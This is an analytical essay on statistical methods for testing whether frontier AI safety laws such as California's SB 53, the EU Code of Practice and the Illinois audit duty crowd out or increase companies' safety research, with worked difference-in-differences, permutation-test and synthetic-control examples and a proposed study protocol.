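Compliance costs also have a rough outside benchmark. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation of all kinds. An AI company could reasonably spend more, but if it attributed 10% of its labour costs to SB 53 alone, it should be able to name the tasks and the people who did them.

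Gaming is easier to detect when the analyst collects related measures that the company has no reason to manipulate. If research openings rise by a third soon after a public scorecard begins counting them, but the number of new researchers doesn't change over the following year, many of the advertisements were probably posted to improve the score. A real expansion would also appear in the company's office space, its compute requests and eventually the author lists of its papers. Faking all of these at once would be much harder than posting a few advertisements.

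## Comparing companies that are bound with companies that are not

Many other possible causes of a change in safety research, such as a hiring boom or better AI agents, affect AI companies whether or not a safety law binds them. Researchers can remove much of this shared influence by taking the change at bound companies and subtracting the change at unbound companies over the same period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

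### A worked example

Suppose a law takes effect for the first of two groups of companies at the start of quarter 5, and the groups have the following average numbers of safety researchers, in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

| Quarter | Bound companies | Comparison companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| 3 | 88 | 38 | 50 |
| 4 | 92 | 42 | 50 |
| 5 | 93 | 46 | 47 |
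| 6 | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| 7 | 97 | 54 | 43 |
| 8 | 99 | 58 | 41 |

The bound companies averaged 86 researchers before the law and 96 after it. The comparison companies went from 36 to 52.

Difference-in-differences = (96 − 86) − (52 − 36) = 10 − 16 = −6

On this estimate, each bound company had six fewer researchers than it would have had without the law, although its research team grew. The same calculation for compliance staff gives the denominator of the displacement ratio. If compliance staff rose from 4 to 20 at the bound companies and from 2 to 4 at the others, the law added 14, and the ratio is 6 / 14, or about 0.43.

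The result can depend on whether the analyst compares numbers or percentages. Suppose a bound company grows from 100 researchers to 120, while a comparison company grows from 20 to 26. The bound company gained 14 more researchers than the other, so it looks like the law increased research. But it grew by 20%, while the other grew by 30%. If it had also grown by 30%, it would have 130 researchers, ten more than it has. The analyst should use whichever measure shows the two groups changing by similar amounts in the years before the law, and choose it before looking at any data from after the law.

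### Checking earlier trends

The method assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, so analysts usually check whether the groups changed by the same amount before the law. In the table they did, since the gap between them stayed at 50 for four quarters.

A survey of recent methods, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), explains why this check is weaker than it looks. Trends that were parallel before a law can still separate afterwards for unrelated reasons. A test may also fail to detect a real difference in the earlier trends. Suppose the bound companies were already falling behind by 1.5 researchers a quarter. The "before" and "after" averages are four quarters apart, so this drift alone would produce the estimate of −6. If the gap also varied randomly by about three researchers a quarter, the quarterly drift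 estimated from four quarters of data would have a standard error of about 1.3, so a test would usually miss it.

An equivalence test assumes that the two groups' trends differed before the regulation unless the data show otherwise. The analyst first decides how large a difference would be negligible, then tests whether the real difference is smaller. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reanalyses data from a 2004 study and casts doubt on the effects that study reported, because trend differences too small for the usual tests to detect could explain them. With only a few quarters of data on AI companies, an equivalence test will often be inconclusive. That result accurately reflects the limits of the data, and is more informative than passing a test that had little chance of failing.

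### Six candidate comparisons

In an ideal natural experiment, a law would bind some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to their research. Frontier AI laws allow six comparisons, some closer to this ideal than others.

| Comparison | Who is compared | When useful data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's revenue line | Developers above and below $500 million | Staff data already; papers from 2027 |
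| EU Code | Signatories and Meta | Staff data already; papers from 2027 |
| Illinois audits | Large developers and smaller ones | Baseline in 2027; results in 2029 |
| Staggered dates | Companies that become bound in different years | Each January, if any company crosses the line |
| Teams within one company | Work close to the legal duties and far from them | Already, if the company shares its records |
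| Independent organisations | Bound companies, and non-profits or universities | Staff data already; papers from 2027 |

SB 53 covers developers on both sides of its revenue threshold, so comparing one just below it with one just above it shows only the effect of the large developers' additional duties, mainly the safety framework. The comparison is also biased because companies cross the threshold by growing. A company whose revenue has doubled will probably hire more researchers anyway, and an analyst could mistake that for the law increasing safety research.

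If many companies were near the threshold, an analyst could use a regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above the threshold with those just below it and assumes they are otherwise alike. If the number of safety researchers at these companies typically varied by 50% around the average and the law lowered it by 20%, the analyst would need about 100 companies on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds, although the number could increase rapidly by 2030.

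Companies choose whether to sign the EU Code, and their reasons for choosing also affect how much safety research they do. A company that already does most of what the Code requires gives up little by signing, so signatories would probably have done more safety research than other companies even without the Code. Meta did not sign but must still obey the AI Act, so comparing it with the signatories can at best show the effect of the Code, not the effect of the Act.

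Comparing companies that signed the Code with companies that did not can be misleading, as the Future of Life Institute's safety grades show. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta, which had refused to sign, rose from D to D+, while xAI, which had signed the Code's safety chapter, fell from D to F. Taken alone, these changes would suggest that signing makes companies less safe. But signing the Code is one of the index's 37 indicators, so the grades partly measure signing itself rather than its effect. Meta was also among five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so refusing to sign had not isolated it from the laws.

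Researchers can also compare companies by how strongly a law affects them. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, did this with stock returns around the time the AI Act was proposed in April 2021. Firms that combined a deeper EU presence with faster AI hiring had higher returns, which suggests that investors valued their experience with EU rules. For SB 53, researchers could measure how much of the required work each company already did in 2024. If compliance displaces research, the companies that had done the least should lose the most research. But share prices can respond within a day, while research takes months. And because the law binds only about five companies, a single unusual one could create or hide the pattern.

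Illinois's audit duty allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than the other laws do. When it begins in January 2028, large developers will already have safety frameworks because of SB 53, so the audit will be their main new task. But probably no large developer will be subject to California's duties and exempt from the audit, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, these companies will offer their models in all three states and nationwide. The comparison group would therefore have to be developers below the revenue threshold, which has the same problems as other comparisons based on that threshold.

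Staggered start dates work well for comparisons when each state has its own employers. A study of minimum wages can compare restaurants in a state that has just raised its minimum with restaurants in a state that will do so next year. The frontier laws bind the same few companies in every state, so New York's start date only adds duties for companies that California already covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which would add start dates but no comparison companies. Companies that cross the revenue threshold in different years do provide some staggering. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) offers methods for studying policies that reach only a few groups, at different times.

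Companies also tend to change their policies everywhere at once. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that responded to EU regulation by redesigning only their services for Europe.

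A company can treat regions differently when it releases a product, so researchers can compare markets. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them, but its data end in May 2026, before enforcement began.

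Safety research can't be divided by market in this way, because a new method for catching deceptive models is useful wherever a company sells its models. Researchers in London may therefore work on a problem because of a Californian law. If a company's London team grows faster than its San Francisco team, that mostly shows where the company prefers to hire.

Comparing teams within one company removes influences that affect the whole company, such as a new round of investment. For example, the work of a team that tests for biological risks is more closely tied to the company's legal duties than the work of a team that studies the theory of agents. If compliance displaces research, the biological risk team should lose research time relative to the agent theory team. This comparison can mislead, because companies move people between teams. Suppose five researchers transfer from the agent theory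 team to the biological risk team and continue doing research. One team loses five researchers and the other gains five, so the difference-in-differences is +10 even though the company does exactly as much research as before.

A triple difference also subtracts the corresponding gap between teams at an unbound company. This removes industry-wide trends, such as growing interest in evaluations, but not the error from transfers between teams. *Three's a crowd* (2026) analyses this weakness of triple differences, which arises when a policy also affects people in the same place whom it doesn't target. Studies of AI companies can address it by following individual researchers and reporting the total for both teams along with the difference. Comparing teams is probably the most useful of the six designs, because it doesn't need many companies. But it can only show which work a law changes, so the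 total is needed to tell whether research shrank.

Independent organisations such as METR have none of the developers' duties, and New York explicitly exempts universities' academic research, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. But these organisations depend on grants and donations, so one large donation could make the bound companies' research appear to fall behind. The laws also create work for them, and an evaluator that grows because developers need external testing doesn't show what would have happened without the law. University groups that do no testing for companies are a better comparison, although they have much less computing power.

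### When the law also affects the comparison group

Bound companies and their comparison group hire from the same small pool of people. Suppose each group has 100 safety researchers. After a law passes, the bound companies give their safety teams more money and hire ten researchers from the comparison group. The totals are now 110 and 90:

(110 − 100) − (90 − 100) = 10 + 10 = 20

The estimate is twice the bound companies' real gain, and the total number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

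Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove the general result that difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect on the group it binds minus its effect on the comparison group, and can't identify either effect separately. An estimate of zero might mean that the law had no effect, or that it increased research equally in both groups, for example by persuading more students to enter the field.

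The estimate is more informative if the analyst knows the direction of the spillover. If the only spillover is that bound companies draw researchers away from the others, τ₀ is negative, so the true effect on the bound companies is lower than the estimate. An estimate of −6 would mean the bound companies lost more than six researchers. Even with an estimate of +20, they could have lost researchers if the comparison group lost more than 20.

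Analysts can record where each new researcher came from to see which way researchers move between the two groups. They should also publish the total number of researchers across both groups, because a move from one group to the other doesn't change that total.

### Testing with very few companies

With so few companies, standard statistical tests are unreliable. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a policy that had no effect, using 100 comparison units. A standard test should have found a significant effect 5% of the time, but it found one 84% of the time when the policy covered one unit and 15% when it covered five. The test uses only the covered units to estimate how much they vary by chance, and a single unit provides no information about that.

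A permutation test avoids this problem. The analyst calculates the difference-in-differences for the companies the law binds, then repeats the calculation for every other way of labelling the same number of companies as bound. The p-value is the share of all these results, including the actual result, that are at least as extreme as the actual result.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers nine companies. If a law bound only one of them, there would be nine possible labellings, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/9, or about 0.11. Even an enormous effect could not pass the usual 0.05 threshold. With one bound company, an analyst needs about 20 comparison companies to pass it. If the law bound five of the nine, the number of labellings would be:

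9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/126, or about 0.008.

For SB 53, the five bound companies would be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other four are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, although Alibaba earns far more than $500 million and would be bound too if one of its models passed the compute threshold. The test treats all 126 labellings as equally likely, as if the companies had been bound at random. But the five bound companies are American and the others are Chinese or French, so a boom in American AI investment could also produce a p-value of 1/126. A small p-value would make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it wouldn't show that the law caused it.

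The five companies also compete for the same staff and investors, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated ones would. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2020) shows that methods designed for few treated units may fail when a policy covers more than one unit and the units' outcomes are correlated. Because the companies' teams differ in size, the smallest can also dominate a result measured in percentages.

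Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, applied a permutation test to the safety frameworks that these laws now govern. Zhu traced commitments from one version of a framework to the next and checked which changes the company's own account identified. The share of changes left unexplained differed by only eight percentage points between accounts that listed changes item by item and accounts that described them in prose. One group had three pairs of versions and the other had five, which gives 56 ways to assign the pairs to groups, and Zhu could not distinguish the difference from chance.

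Studies that compare two countries have even fewer units to compare. In a thesis, Ion compared France with the UK and found that businesses' rate of AI adoption was 35 percentage points lower where an AI policy existed. With one country in each group, there are only two ways to assign the policy, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/2. Ion also warns that the policy had been in place for only a year.

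Data from many periods can partly make up for having few companies. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin, 2026) proposes ranking the change in the gap between the two groups after a law against the changes in earlier periods. The method works even if one group was already steadily pulling ahead, as long as the typical size of the changes was stable. If the law has no effect, the latest of 20 changes has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so a 5% test needs 19 earlier changes, or almost five years of quarterly data. For SB 53, that means going back to early 2021. Many of these companies' safety teams were far smaller then or did not exist, so the typical size of the changes has probably not been stable.

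### Synthetic control

An analyst can weight the comparison companies so that together they resemble a particular bound company. Economists call this weighted mix a synthetic control. Suppose a bound company's research team grew by 10% a quarter before a law, while two comparison companies' teams grew by 4% and 16%. An equal mix of the two grows at about 10%. If the mix later grows by 12% a quarter and the bound company by 8%, the estimated effect of the law is −4 percentage points a quarter.

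This works only if a suitable mix exists. The weights normally can't be negative and must add up to 100%, so no mix of those two companies could match one that grew by 20%. The bound developers include the industry's leaders, which may have outgrown every available comparison company. With eight comparison companies and only eight earlier quarters, the weights may also fit random variation, in which case the mix would match the past almost perfectly but predict the future poorly.

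*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that spillovers can distort a synthetic control more than an ordinary comparison. Suppose a bound company hires eight researchers from one of eight comparison companies. The comparison figure falls by one researcher in an ordinary average, but by 4.8 in a synthetic control that gives that company 60% of the weight. Leaving the company out removes the error but may also remove the best match, because developers recruit from the companies most like themselves.

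### A study protocol

An analyst who can choose among six comparisons, six measures and four time windows has 144 possible estimates. If a law had no effect, about seven of them would still be statistically significant by chance in a valid test at the 5% level. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) describes a related danger, that researchers may try many bad designs until they find one with apparently parallel earlier trends.

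To prevent this, analysts should publish their choices before they see the results. For SB 53, much of the data is already public, but there is still time to do it for the Illinois audits. The published plan should fix:

1. The coding rule. It helps to try the rule on a sample from outside the study first. Zhu froze a set of coding rules, but the first round of coding raised six questions, and a second version followed the next day.
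2. The companies and their duties. The analyst should save every version of each company's safety framework, because the coding rule counts a task as required if the framework promises it. By Zhu's stricter standard, companies' own accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance framework from the site that hosts it, which would make it hard to know what the company had promised in those months.
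3. The window. One option is to compare the four quarters before lawmakers proposed a duty with the first four quarters after it took effect, leaving out the time in between.
4. One main comparison and one main measure. Research FTEs, counted by actual work, are closest to the question. An outsider without access to company records could count named researchers whose recent work meets the five criteria for research.
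5. The decision thresholds. For example, the analyst could conclude that there was crowding out if research is at least 10% below its counterfactual and the whole confidence interval is below zero, with the reverse for crowding in. If the whole interval lies within 10% of the counterfactual, the law had no material effect. Any other result is inconclusive.
6. A false date. The analyst should first run the study as if the law had taken effect on a date when nothing changed. If the method finds an effect then, it needs repair before anyone applies it to the real date.

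The plan should also name the statistical tests. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from every method with reasonable assumptions. Relying on the largest p-value controls false positives if at least one method is valid, but it makes real effects easier to miss. With nine companies, the study could easily be inconclusive, so the analyst should commit to publishing even an inconclusive result.

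### Combining the measures

Supporting measures are useful only if the analyst accounts for how closely they are related. For example, a hiring freeze lowers research openings, then research staff, then the research budget. These declines all result from one decision, so they are not three separate signs of displacement.

If k measures are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as this number of independent measures:

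n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With six measures and a correlation of 0.6, n is 6 / 4, or 1.5. The correlation should be estimated from random changes in the measures in the years before the law. Those years are few, so assuming a high value is safer.

Treating related measures as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose three measures of safety research all fall, and each fall is three times as likely if regulation displaces research as if it has no effect. If the measures are independent, the three falls together are 27 times as likely. If one hiring freeze caused all three, they are still only about three times as likely.

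A practical solution is to group the measures into people (staff and job openings), resources (budgets and compute) and published papers, and reach one verdict for each group. Agreement between groups is stronger evidence than agreement within one, but the groups are not fully independent, because fewer researchers will also use less compute and write fewer papers. Averaging groups that disagree would hide useful information. For example, a fall in published papers without a fall in people or compute could mean that companies are vetting papers more strictly rather than doing less research.

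### Interviews and internal documents

When numbers show that research fell after a law took effect, the people who made the decisions may know why. Social scientists call such accounts process evidence. In the interview study *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), ten participants either did not know the AI Act or had taken no specific measures to comply with it. Another said the Act was always in the back of their mind, but did not know about its environmental requirements. Given these answers, the Act would be an unlikely cause of any change in these companies' energy use after it passed.

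Interviewers studying displacement should ask about particular decisions before they mention any law. "Why did the detection project lose three people in March?" is a better question than "Has SB 53 reduced your research?", because people may answer the second with their opinion of the law. Interviewers should put the same question separately to the head of the project, a researcher who left it and the person who approved the move, because managers may blame a law for an unpopular decision they made for commercial reasons.

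Internal documents from the time of a decision are better evidence than memories. A staffing request might list the EU Code as a reason to hire two researchers, or a memo might show that managers moved three people to an audit and canceled their project. These documents can become public through leaks or lawsuits. The Illinois audit reports may also help. KPMG notes that companies must keep the unredacted reports for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, so a court might be able to obtain them long after the decisions they describe.

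Leaks and lawsuits produce a biased selection of documents. People leak what worries them, and lawyers look for whatever helps their client, so a memo about a cancelled project is more likely to become public than one approving a new team. The analyst should decide in advance which documents would change the conclusion, and look equally hard for evidence that regulation displaced research and evidence that it increased it. If a memo proves that a company moved three researchers because of an audit, the analyst still has to find out whether the company replaced them before concluding that research shrank.
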